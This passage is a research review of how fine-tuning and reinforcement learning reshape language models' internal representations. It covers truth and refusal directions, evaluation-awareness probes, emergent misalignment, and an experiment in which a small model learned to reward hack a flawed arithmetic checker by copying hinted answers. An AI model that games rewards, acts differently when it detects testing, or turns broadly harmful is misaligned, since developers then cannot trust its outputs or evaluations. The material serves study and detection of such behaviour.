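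Plotting layers and training steps on separate axes prevents the common mistake of confusing the order in which a network computes things with the order in which it learned them. A curve across layers shows the order of computation within a single pass, while a curve across checkpoints shows when the network learned to do it. These orders can differ. An answer that becomes readable only at layer 10 may have been readable there since early in training, while a feature at layer 2 may have developed late. Finding out when reasoning appeared therefore requires comparing the same layers at several checkpoints, because changes in probe scores or canonical correlations with depth in a finished model don't show when it was learned.

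### Small changes during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's mathematics scores. To find out what changes inside the model, Du, Tang and colleagues (*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during GRPO training on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions, or features, and represents each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, so that each feature referred to the same direction in every checkpoint.

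Du and colleagues measured how much each feature's average activation changed from the first checkpoint to the last. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The features that grew stronger responded mostly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the symbols that enclose formulas. Those that grew weaker responded to the things and units in the problem and to connecting text. The measurements were taken at the last token of the prompt, so changes that arise only while the model is writing could be larger.

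Adding the strengthened features to the original model's activations had much the same effect as the training:

| Measure | Original model | After reinforcement learning | Original model with added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| Any answer in the required format | 9.2% | 53.3% | 60.0% |

Accuracy changed much less when correct answers were counted in any format. Most of the apparent improvement in mathematics therefore came from better presentation of answers, as Qwen2.5-7B's written answers also suggested.

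The timing supports this interpretation, since about 86% of the total strengthening of features took place in the first 50 training steps. When Du and colleagues trained for 2,000 more steps, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that reasoning improved more slowly. All their percentages would fit a test set of 120 problems. If the test set was that size, the 10.8-point gain has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so it is probably real, but not certain.

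Du and colleagues then asked whether the base model could already solve the problems that reinforcement learning seemed to teach it to solve. They found 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, every problem had at least one correct answer.

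This is good evidence that training made existing solutions more likely, but allowing 64 attempts makes the test lenient. The model's answers to these problems were already right 23.5% of the time on average, and even a problem with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 96% chance of being solved at least once in 64 attempts. The model can also reach the right final number through wrong reasoning. The result comes from a short training run on fairly easy problems, so it doesn't rule out that longer training on harder problems could produce new solutions.

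One experiment complicates the view that post-training only activates a reasoning ability the model already has. Du and colleagues found that removing a small set of arithmetic features substantially lowered accuracy in mathematics, but adding these features to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain as it writes, which adding a constant vector can't replace.

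### Do reasoning models represent text better?

If reinforcement learning deepened a model's understanding of what it reads, the model's activations might also be more useful for other tasks. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* using embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. They took four pairs of models from before and after RLVR and trained each model as an embedding model in the same way.

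Across three benchmarks, the differences ranged from −0.26 to +0.67 points. The largest, for Qwen3-4B on code, had a standard deviation of only 0.03 over three runs, so Chan and colleagues' description of the pairs as statistically identical isn't quite right. But the differences are small and vary in sign, so they don't show a general improvement in how these models represent text. In a comparison pair that differed by supervised fine-tuning, the score on the multilingual benchmark fell by 12.03 points.

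To explain the result, they compared the models' activations directly. Linear CKA dropped between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its R1Distill version, but stayed high between the R1Distill version and a model trained from it with prolonged reinforcement learning. For each pair, they also measured how much each token's nearest neighbours overlapped between the two models, dividing the number of neighbours in both sets by the number in either.

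| Change | Overlap, 5 neighbours | Overlap, 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0.052 | 0.132 |
| Prolonged reinforcement learning | 0.455 | 0.577 |

An overlap of 0.455 means that about three of the five nearest neighbours stayed the same, while 0.052 means that fewer than one did. Reinforcement learning therefore kept the overall arrangement of the activations but changed many local relationships, and such changes can occur despite a high CKA score.

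The model that Chan and colleagues treat as the starting point for reinforcement learning had already learned to write long chains of thought through distillation. The high similarity therefore shows that further reinforcement learning changed a reasoning model relatively little, but not how much the activations changed when distillation first made it a reasoning model.

The distillation results also show that similarity scores and probe scores can diverge. Zhang and colleagues' smaller replication included the same two models, and no model in that family improved on the base model's early probe by more than 5.9 points on any task tested. Yet distillation rearranged the activations so much that few tokens kept their nearest neighbours.

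### Whether a reasoning direction stays fixed

Some researchers have proposed that a single direction separates inputs that need reasoning from those that need only memory. The training method DiRL finds this direction before reinforcement learning begins and uses it as a fixed guide throughout. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), Nabi tested whether such a direction remained valid after GRPO.

He gave Qwen3-0.6B 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions with similar length distributions. At the best layer, the difference between the two groups' mean activations separated them with an AUROC of 1.00. After GRPO the AUROC was still 1.00, but the direction had changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. For logistic regression probes, the similarity was 0.445.

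It is doubtful that this direction represents reasoning. Mathematics problems and trivia questions have very different vocabularies, and a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached an AUROC of 0.991, so the experiment may have tracked how the model represents a topic. The cosine between the logistic regression probes is also weak evidence of movement. There were fewer examples (400) than activations (1,024), so even two probes from the same checkpoint could differ considerably. The difference of means does not have this problem.

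The large rotation Nabi measured also contrasts with the small changes that Du and colleagues and Chan and colleagues found. He used a GRPO model that someone else had published. If its developer started from a different version of Qwen3-0.6B, the measured rotation would include the effects of other training.

Even if the direction really did rotate by 63 degrees, the old one could still be useful, because a frozen probe for a well-separated property can keep an AUROC of about 0.9 at that angle. Anyone who relies on a fixed direction during reinforcement learning should therefore test it on new checkpoints, using mathematics problems and factual questions that share the same vocabulary.

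## Truthfulness, refusal and misalignment after post-training

Post-training can preserve a direction from pretraining, change it, or create a new one. To find out which happened, researchers extract a direction from the base model and check whether it still works in the post-trained models. This is fairly easy for truth, because a statement is true or false whichever model processes it, but harder for refusal, because base models seldom refuse. The next section covers sycophancy and the overall geometry of post-training.

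### Truth directions

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with two post-trained versions of each: the developer's Instruct model and a model with SFT only. Ai2 made the Llama SFT model from Meta's base model, so it is not a stage on the way to Meta's Instruct model, although they describe the SFT models as intermediate.

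Each prompt showed four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and then a new statement for the model to label. The truth direction was the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at the last token. The researchers fitted it on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. The table gives accuracy for Llama.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model (%) | Instruct probe on Instruct model (%) | Base probe on Instruct model (%) |
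|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

When both probes were tested on the Instruct model, the base model's probe did better than the Instruct model's own on three of the six datasets. Steering the Instruct model by adding the base model's direction to its activations shifted its answers between TRUE and FALSE about as much as adding the Instruct model's own direction did. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, the two effects never differed by more than 0.04.

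This is good evidence that something carried over, but the direction may represent only the answer the model is about to give rather than truth, like the truth probes fitted on honest answers. Reversing the labels in the four examples, so that the model has to answer FALSE to a true statement, would show which of the two it represents.

Du, Li and colleagues also examined where the models retrieve facts. They ran a false statement through a model, replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a true statement, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. They repeated this for every layer and token to map which locations affect the answer. For Llama, the maps of the base and post-trained models had a correlation of at least 0.979 on every dataset.

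They then copied activations between models. Copying from the base model into a post-trained one nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. The post-trained models could therefore still use the old representations of facts but had also developed new ones that the base model could not use. Applying only the base model's probes to the post-trained models would miss these new representations.

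### Refusal directions

Du, Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. In Llama, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both post-trained models. They concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly.

The results for the SFT model are more mixed than this summary suggests. Adding the base model's direction to activations on harmless requests made the SFT model refuse most of them, while the Instruct model still answered nearly all of them. On harmful requests, the base direction barely changed either model's behaviour. The SFT model's direction, however, made the Instruct model refuse harmless requests almost as reliably as the Instruct model's own direction did. The two models came from separate post-training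 runs, so similar training data may produce partly interchangeable refusal directions.

A direction extracted in this way mixes the content of a request with the decision to refuse it. Let *c* be the average difference in activations due to content, *r* the difference due to refusing, and *q* the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. The difference of means is then roughly

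Δ = *c* + *q* · *r*.

The base model refused about a fifth of the harmful requests, so *q* was about 0.2, compared with about 0.98 in the post-trained models. Δ would therefore rotate even if *c* and *r* stayed the same. If *c* and *r* are perpendicular, the rotation is at most 41 degrees (a cosine of 0.75).

That is too little to explain a very low cosine, so something else must also differ. Post-training may have created a new refusal direction. But the researchers chose the layer and token position that most affected refusal separately for each model, and directions from different layers or positions can have a low similarity for that reason alone. Tsatsos measured the same kind of difference between safe and unsafe prompts and found rotations of only 17 to 35 degrees. Repeating the comparison at fixed layers and positions would help distinguish these explanations.

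OLMo's published training stages allow a more direct comparison. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found a working refusal direction in OLMo-2 1B by the SFT checkpoint but not in the base model, and later stages roughly preserved it. Tsatsos's harmfulness probes worked in both base models and their successors. Together, these results suggest that post-training largely teaches models to refuse using a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that probes can already read after pretraining.

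### Evaluation awareness across the Olmo 3 stages

Heidari and colleagues found an evaluation-awareness direction in the Olmo 3 base models, and nearly all of its change in post-training came during SFT. They built the direction from 16 pairs of prompts that gave the model the same task with different framings, such as talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those from later stages was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model (angles of about 44 and 34 degrees). Among the directions from SFT, DPO and the final Think model, it was at least 0.998.

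Such close agreement shows that DPO and reinforcement learning hardly changed how the model represents these particular framings. Noël's results suggest that another wording of the same contrast could give a quite different direction, so the figure may be weak evidence about evaluation awareness in general. The test prompts are another weakness, because they came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations, which differ in topic, style and length. At several layers of the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the direction tended to rank real conversations as more test-like than the benchmark prompts.

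Heidari and colleagues sampled three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 score them for written signs of awareness. A score of 1 meant a weak or ambiguous hint, such as calling the question a trap. Scores of 2 and 3 required explicit awareness. The table converts their percentages into counts out of 3,000 responses.

| Stage | 7B, ambiguous | 7B, explicit | 32B, ambiguous | 32B, explicit |
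|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| SFT | 107 | 5 | 99 | 2 |
| DPO | 68 | 7 | 111 | 4 |
| Think | 91 | 6 | 179 | 4 |

The increase after pretraining consists entirely of ambiguous hints. Explicit statements may have become rarer, though the numbers are small. Many of the hints are genuine speculation that the user might be testing the model. But the researchers also switched on written-out reasoning where it was available, which gave those models more opportunity to speculate about the user's motives.

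The scoring instructions matter even more. With a looser 0–100 scale, the judge gave a nonzero score to 9% of the 7B base model's responses and 67% of the SFT model's. Heidari and colleagues read 80 responses from the final Qwen and Olmo models that scored high on the loose scale and zero on the strict one. Only four mentioned evaluation, and most of the others discussed how to follow the instructions or play an assigned role. Someone using only the loose scale would have reported that evaluation awareness rose sharply during SFT.

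On average, the internal and written signals both increased at SFT. They then diverged in the 32B model, where the direction stayed fixed while the number of ambiguous hints rose from 99 to 179. Heidari and colleagues cite Bharadwaj and Kirk, who found that written awareness in OLMo 3 rose with SFT, fell with DPO and rose again with RLVR. The 7B counts follow this pattern, but the 32B count did not fall with DPO.

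The signals barely matched on individual prompts. The largest rank correlation between probe scores and judge scores in the final 7B model was 0.159, but that number looks smaller than it is because so few responses received a nonzero score. If a share *p* of the responses do, and the few scores above 1 are treated as 1, then

ρ = √(3*p*(1 − *p*)) · (2 · AUROC − 1),

where the AUROC measures how well the probe predicts which responses will receive a nonzero score. At *p* = 0.032, even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only 0.31, and 0.159 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. The stronger evidence against the probe is that a random direction reached 0.124, or an AUROC of 0.70. In the 7B base model the ceiling is 0.12, so a rise in correlation between the base and Think models could come largely from the larger number of nonzero scores.

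The effect of steering doesn't follow a single pattern either. In the 7B model, it grew with every stage. In the 32B model, it was largest at the base stage, smaller after SFT and DPO, and somewhat larger again in the Think model. Heidari and colleagues' summary that the effect grows with every stage is therefore true only of the 7B model.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow domain starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on insecure code. Turner and colleagues then produced it with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusal. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that misaligned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions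 but showed no strong change on a standard benchmark of harmful requests.

Also in 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that separately fine-tuned models develop similar directions for this misalignment, and that a direction from one model can suppress the behaviour in another. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether such models also share the components that produce the misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on each of Turner and colleagues' three kinds of advice. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

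In each model, the misalignment direction was the mean activations over 50 misaligned answers minus the means over 50 aligned answers to the same questions. At layer 23 of 36, fine-tuning had moved the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, towards this direction on all ten validation prompts. The shift was small, with cosine similarity increasing by 0.07 to 0.09 on average.

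They next studied attention heads, units within each layer that move information between token positions. They copied each of 368 heads from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far it moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked among the top five in all three fine-tuned models. As a test, they replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those from the original model and counted misaligned answers to nine new prompts.

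| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers (%) | After replacing the top five heads (%) | After replacing random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The replacement results are evidence that a few shared heads account for much of the effect, at least on these nine prompts. The direction is weaker evidence that the three models converged, because Haseeb and Tahir calculated it from the same answers in every model, all written by the medical model, and the three models share nearly all their weights. The original model would also have different activations for harmful and harmless answers, so the three directions could be alike even if fine-tuning had changed none of them. Showing convergence would require comparing each direction with the one from the original model.

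Some of what determines the misalignment exists before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on various narrow datasets and scored their answers to more than 1,700 questions. Across questions, the harmlessness of a fine-tuned model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.3 with that of the pretrained model's answers, so pretrained behaviour accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions.

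The activations for the questions predicted more. They explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning, whether they came from the pretrained model or from the instruct model before that fine-tuning. Activations encode a question's topic, and a question about money or medicine gives more scope for harmful advice than one about grammar, so the activations could predict the scores even if the earlier models had no misalignment direction. Comparing the activations with a predictor that uses only the words of each question would show how much they add.

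An honesty direction also appears to survive fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty direction from the original model raised the honesty score to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method, and cut the misaligned rate to 24.2% or 20.8%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. However, the experiment shows only that the original direction still works for steering, and a steering vector, like a frozen probe, can keep working after the model's own direction has rotated moderately.

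### Whether misalignment appears abruptly

Turner and colleagues reported that emergent misalignment appears in a sharp transition during fine-tuning, and that the change is visible in the weights. They used the simplest form of LoRA, a single rank-1 adapter. For an activation *h*, the adapter adds a multiple of (*a · h*)*b*, so the vector *a* determines when the adapter acts and the vector *b* determines the direction it adds. A sudden change in the direction of either vector would be an internal marker for the onset of misalignment.

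Rao and colleagues looked for this marker in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while training it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At each step *t*, they calculated the cosine similarity between *v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ and *v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ, where *v* is one of the adapter's vectors. The similarity is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has just reversed. The similarity spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase, but the spike did not coincide with a change in misaligned answers. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, both when the model was becoming more aligned and when it was becoming less aligned.

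This failure to replicate the marker is not decisive, because the comparison they cite is between the spike from the run with one adapter and misalignment scores from a run with adapters throughout the network. However, they report that the pattern was equally uninformative in both set-ups.

When training alternated between risky advice and safe examples, just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

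Their results cast doubt on how easily training reverses emergent misalignment and on its proposed marker in the weights, but little doubt on its existence. The model became misaligned in the first phase, when it had seen only risky answers, so a difference in length between the two datasets can't explain the misalignment.

The misaligned behaviour itself may also emerge less abruptly than it appears to. In most of the cases Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues studied, misalignment rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the training loss fell. The loss sometimes fell very quickly and then levelled off, which would make misalignment appear to jump when plotted against training steps. Varying the learning-rate schedule did not produce models that learned the risky advice equally well but were clearly better aligned.

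The scoring threshold can make the transition look even sharper. Rao and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting a response as misaligned only if a judge scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and training steadily lowers their mean. The share of misaligned responses is then 0.1% at a mean of 75, 2% at 60, 16% at 45 and 50% at 30. Plotting the mean score as well would show the earlier decline.

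Neither the weights nor the thresholded scores show when the internal shift begins. To find out, one could take the shift that Haseeb and Tahir found at the end of the prompt, measure it at every saved checkpoint using a direction from the original model, and compare it with the mean alignment score.

### Reward hacking and the baseline for early warning

If an internal signal appeared before the behaviour, a probe could warn developers during training. A small experiment tested this for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. The experimenter used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to evaluate arithmetic expressions. The answer checker was deliberately flawed and accepted both the correct answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus.

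The model never found the flaw by itself, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added an example of copying such a hint, and made the expressions longer. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time.

A linear probe on the trained model's activations then separated hacked from honest responses almost perfectly. The table compares it with simpler checks.

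| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the response, best layer | 0.998 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.565 |
| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| Model's own probability for its output | 0.91 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.54 |

Checking whether the answer matched the hint identified every hack without using activations. The only prediction made before the model wrote anything, at the last prompt token, was close to chance. A probe on the first few generated tokens scored 0.996, but hacked responses were only a few tokens long, so those tokens already contained the copied answer.

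A less obvious hack would have been a better test. The experimenter changed the checker to require several lines of working, hoping the model would write plausible steps and then give the hinted answer. Instead, the model learned to calculate the answer, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment used one tiny model with one run per setting, so larger models may well learn hacks that are harder to see in the output.

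The experiment shows that a probe claimed to give early warning needs to be compared with checks on the model's outputs, as well as with shuffled labels and an untrained network. The probe should detect the problem at an earlier checkpoint than the best available output check, with the same rate of false alarms. Sampling outputs is a demanding baseline because, if 1% of responses are hacks that a program can recognize, 500 samples will include at least one 99% of the time.

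The false-alarm rate matters because the behaviour is rare when a warning would be most useful. If one response in 1,000 is a hack, a probe that catches every hack but flags 1% of honest responses will raise about ten false alarms for every hack it catches. An AUROC calculated on a balanced test set doesn't reveal this problem.

To give early warning, a probe must also be trained before the behaviour appears. The arithmetic probe was trained on examples of the hack it was meant to predict, and a developer who already has such examples no longer needs a warning. A realistic test would fit the probe on other kinds of hack, freeze it, and apply it throughout a new training run. Its score could still drift if training changes the activations linearly, so the test should include honest runs to measure how often the probe gives false alarms.

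## How far supervised and reward-based training move a model's representations

Several recent studies report that SFT moves a model's representations further than preference or reward training does. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the internal structure behind a behaviour, while reward training mostly changes how the model uses the structure it already has. They used DPO as the reward training and studied sycophancy and repetition, in which a model gets stuck repeating the same text.

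The log-odds of a behaviour can be modelled as *β · z* + *τ*, where *z* = *U*ᵀ*h* is the position of the activations *h* within a small subspace *U*. Training can change the behaviour by moving the subspace (rewriting). It can also leave the subspace in place and change where inputs fall within it, or how strongly the output depends on that position (reweighting).

### From a sparse probe to a subspace

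The feed-forward part of each transformer layer contains thousands of units. Wang and colleagues averaged each unit's activation over the tokens that show a behaviour, such as repetition or sycophancy, and fitted a logistic regression to separate examples with the behaviour from examples without it. They penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most weights to exactly zero, and kept the units with positive weights. Across 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, this left 20 to 61 units for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy.

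They then found the principal components of the selected units' activations and kept enough to explain 90% of the variance. For sycophancy, this took 2 to 22 components, with a median of 8.

They repeated the procedure with each unit's contribution to its layer's output. For a unit with activation *h*ⱼ and outgoing weights *w*ⱼ in a layer with output *o*, the contribution is |*h*ⱼ| ‖*w*ⱼ‖ / ‖*o*‖. A very active unit can contribute little if its outgoing weights are small. The formula doesn't measure whether the unit reinforces or opposes the rest of the layer's output.

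A weakness of the method is that principal components capture the directions of greatest variance, whether or not that variance is related to the behaviour. For sycophancy, the cosine similarity between the first component of the activations and the probe's direction averaged 0.06 across the 23 models, no more than expected for two random directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for the training experiments, the similarity was 0.003. A large part of the "sycophancy subspace" may therefore represent other differences between the texts, such as topic or style.

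### Matching the subspaces of 23 models

Units in different models don't correspond, so Wang and colleagues used CCA to compare the models' subspaces on the same sycophancy examples. As a baseline, they repeated the comparison with the same number of randomly chosen units.

| Correlation between models | Activations | Activations, random units | Contributions | Contributions, random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
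| First canonical correlation | 0.938 | 0.367 | 0.974 | 0.317 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.515 | 0.222 | 0.648 | 0.233 |

With 6,678 examples and at most a few dozen components, the limited number of inputs would by itself produce a mean correlation below 0.1. The random units' higher scores probably come from properties of the text that most language models represent.

The first canonical correlation overstates how similar the models are, because it measures only the best-matching pair of directions that CCA can find. If two models have eight components each, with a first correlation of 0.938 and a mean of 0.515 across all eight, the other seven average only 0.45.

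The shared labels raise the first correlation further. The probes selected units in every model for separating the same two groups of examples, so any two subspaces should share at least that distinction. The squared distance between the two groups, measured in within-class standard deviations, averages at least 7.82 for activations. With balanced classes, a direction with that separation has a squared correlation with the labels of 7.82/(4 + 7.82), or 0.66. Two models whose scores had nothing in common except the labels would therefore have a correlation of about 0.66.

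Random units don't control for this, because nobody selected them to separate the labels. A better check would be to run CCA separately on the sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples, so that the labels can't contribute to the correlation.

The mean correlation is less affected, since the labels account for only one direction. It is more than twice the random baseline, which is good evidence of partial similarity. For activations, the mean correlation was 0.754 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, 0.627 within a family and 0.480 between families. For contributions, it was 0.798, 0.677 and 0.639 respectively. Models from different families therefore seem to agree more in how much the selected units contribute to the output than in how active those units are.

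### Overlap and principal angles

Checkpoints of one model share the same units, so their subspaces can be compared directly. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of *U*ₐ and *U*_b are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span two *r*-dimensional subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of *U*ₐᵀ*U*_b. The overlap is the average squared cosine:

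*S* = ‖*U*ₐᵀ*U*_b‖² / *r* = (1/*r*) Σᵢ cos² θᵢ.

Suppose a model has three units, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the base model's subspace is the plane containing *x* and *y*. After training, the subspace is the plane containing *x* and a direction 60 degrees from *y* towards *z*. The first principal angle is 0 degrees because both planes contain *x*, and the second is 60 degrees. The overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, and the mean angle is 30 degrees. A rotation within the original plane would leave the overlap at 1.

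Canonical correlations are also cosines of principal angles, but these angles are between the sets of patterns that the two representations can produce across inputs. Canonical correlations therefore stay the same if information moves from one group of units to another, whereas subspace overlap falls.

Two random *r*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space have an expected overlap of *r*/*d*, which is the chance level. The sycophancy probe selected 92 units in Llama 3.1 8B (*d* = 92), and the published distances imply subspaces of 28 or 29 dimensions (*r*), so the chance level is about 0.3.

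### Subspaces during training

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of each behaviour, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. The table gives each final checkpoint's overlap with the base model. The behaviour score for repetition is the rate of repeated three-character sequences, and the score for sycophancy is the model's preference for sycophantic over truthful answers.

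| Behaviour and training | Overlap, trained for more | Behaviour score | Overlap, trained for less | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, SFT | 0.693 | 0.723 | 0.711 | 0.372 |
| Repetition, DPO | 0.960 | 0.403 | 0.920 | 0.434 |
| Repetition, SFT then DPO | 0.598 | 0.942 | 0.604 | 0.565 |
| Sycophancy, SFT | 0.773 | 0.646 | 0.804 | 0.330 |
| Sycophancy, DPO | 0.938 | 0.474 | 0.939 | 0.436 |
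| Sycophancy, SFT then DPO | 0.721 | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.297 |

Subspace overlap with the base model averages 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO, with mean angles of 25.1 and 7.6 degrees respectively. The DPO subspaces also stayed close to the base model's at intermediate checkpoints.

But DPO also changed behaviour much less than SFT did. For sycophancy, the two SFT runs ended 0.32 apart in preference score, while the two DPO runs ended 0.04 apart. For repetition, the DPO model trained to repeat more repeated slightly less than the one trained to repeat less. When training barely changes a behaviour, there is little reason to expect the subspace behind it to move.

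DPO had a larger effect on repetition when it followed SFT, raising the rate from 0.723 to 0.942 in the run trained for longer. Across the four SFT-then-DPO runs, the DPO stage lowered the overlap with the base model by a further 0.09 on average, compared with 0.06 for DPO applied directly to the base model. This suggests that DPO can also move these subspaces.

One result supports the original claim. In the SFT-then-DPO run for more sycophancy, the DPO stage raised the model's perplexity on truthful answers from 11.7 to 1,485, meaning these answers became far less likely, but overlap fell by only 0.05. DPO can evidently change some output probabilities greatly while moving the subspace very little.

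### What the overlap may be counting

The repetition results are peculiar because they closely match the values expected if training had replaced exactly one or two of 25 directions with perpendicular ones. The published distance *d* and overlap *S* satisfy *d*² = *r*(1 − *S*), which gives *r* = 25 for both DPO runs. Replacing one direction would give an overlap of 24/25 = 0.96 and a mean angle of 90/25 = 3.6 degrees, and replacing two would give 0.92 and 7.2 degrees. The reported overlaps are 0.9600 and 0.9200, and the reported mean angles are 3.59 and 7.20 degrees.

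The most likely explanation is that the probe selected one or two different units at the new checkpoint. The base model's probe had selected only 26 units, so a 25-dimensional subspace includes nearly all the variation among them, and the overlap between two such subspaces mostly measures how many units the probes share. By the same calculation, SFT for more repetition replaced the equivalent of about seven of 24 directions.

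A sparse probe can select different units even if the model has hardly changed. If two units carry almost the same signal, the sparsity penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the activations can reverse the choice. Each swap counts as a 90-degree rotation. Using the base model's units at every checkpoint would prevent this.

The sycophancy angles don't fit this pattern, but much of the apparent movement under DPO may be measurement error. At step 6, the DPO runs for more and less sycophancy had identical results to every published digit, including an overlap of 0.9498. Unless the two entries describe the same checkpoint, the two models had barely begun to differ, so training is unlikely to explain most of the drop from 1. By step 60, the overlap had fallen only slightly further, to 0.94.

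Wang and colleagues also used a version of the frozen-probe protocol. They projected each new checkpoint's activations onto the base model's subspace and compared the class separation there with that in the checkpoint's own subspace. After SFT, the base subspace retained 94% of the separation in both repetition runs, and 97% and 81% in the sycophancy runs. After DPO, it retained between 99% and 110%. Above 100%, the base subspace separated the classes better than the checkpoint's own, so differences of a few per cent are probably noise. In most of the SFT runs, the base subspace still separated the examples almost as well as the checkpoint's own, so "rewriting" is too strong a word for the change.

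The evidence for reweighting is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that high overlap doesn't show what changed the behaviour. Their estimates of where inputs fall within the subspace and how strongly the output responds varied with the behaviour and the measurement method.

### Why online reinforcement learning may move a model less

DPO learns from fixed answers, whereas online reinforcement learning repeatedly samples new answers from the model it is training. *RL's Razor* argues that this sampling explains why reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier abilities.

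The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared how much general ability each method preserved at the same performance on the new task. GRPO preserved nearly all of it, while SFT lost more as its performance on the new task improved. Similarity to the original model, measured with CKNNA, the nearest-neighbour version of CKA, was 0.94 after GRPO and 0.56 after SFT.

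Two objections to the DPO results don't apply to this comparison, because both methods had learned the new task equally well and no explicit penalty kept the reinforcement-learning model close to its starting point.

*RL's Razor* found that forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs had moved on the new task. It measured this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(*y*) log [π₀(*y*) / π(*y*)],

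where π₀(*y*) and π(*y*) are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to an answer *y*. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a much smaller network.

The small network had to classify images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct answer, so the network could keep giving the ones it was already likely to give. SFT used one arbitrarily chosen set of correct labels, which could force the network to change its answers without becoming more accurate.

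The researchers then calculated which correct labels would change the network's outputs least. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. The difference therefore came mainly from the data, because SFT preserved old abilities just as well when its target answers were close to what the network already produced.

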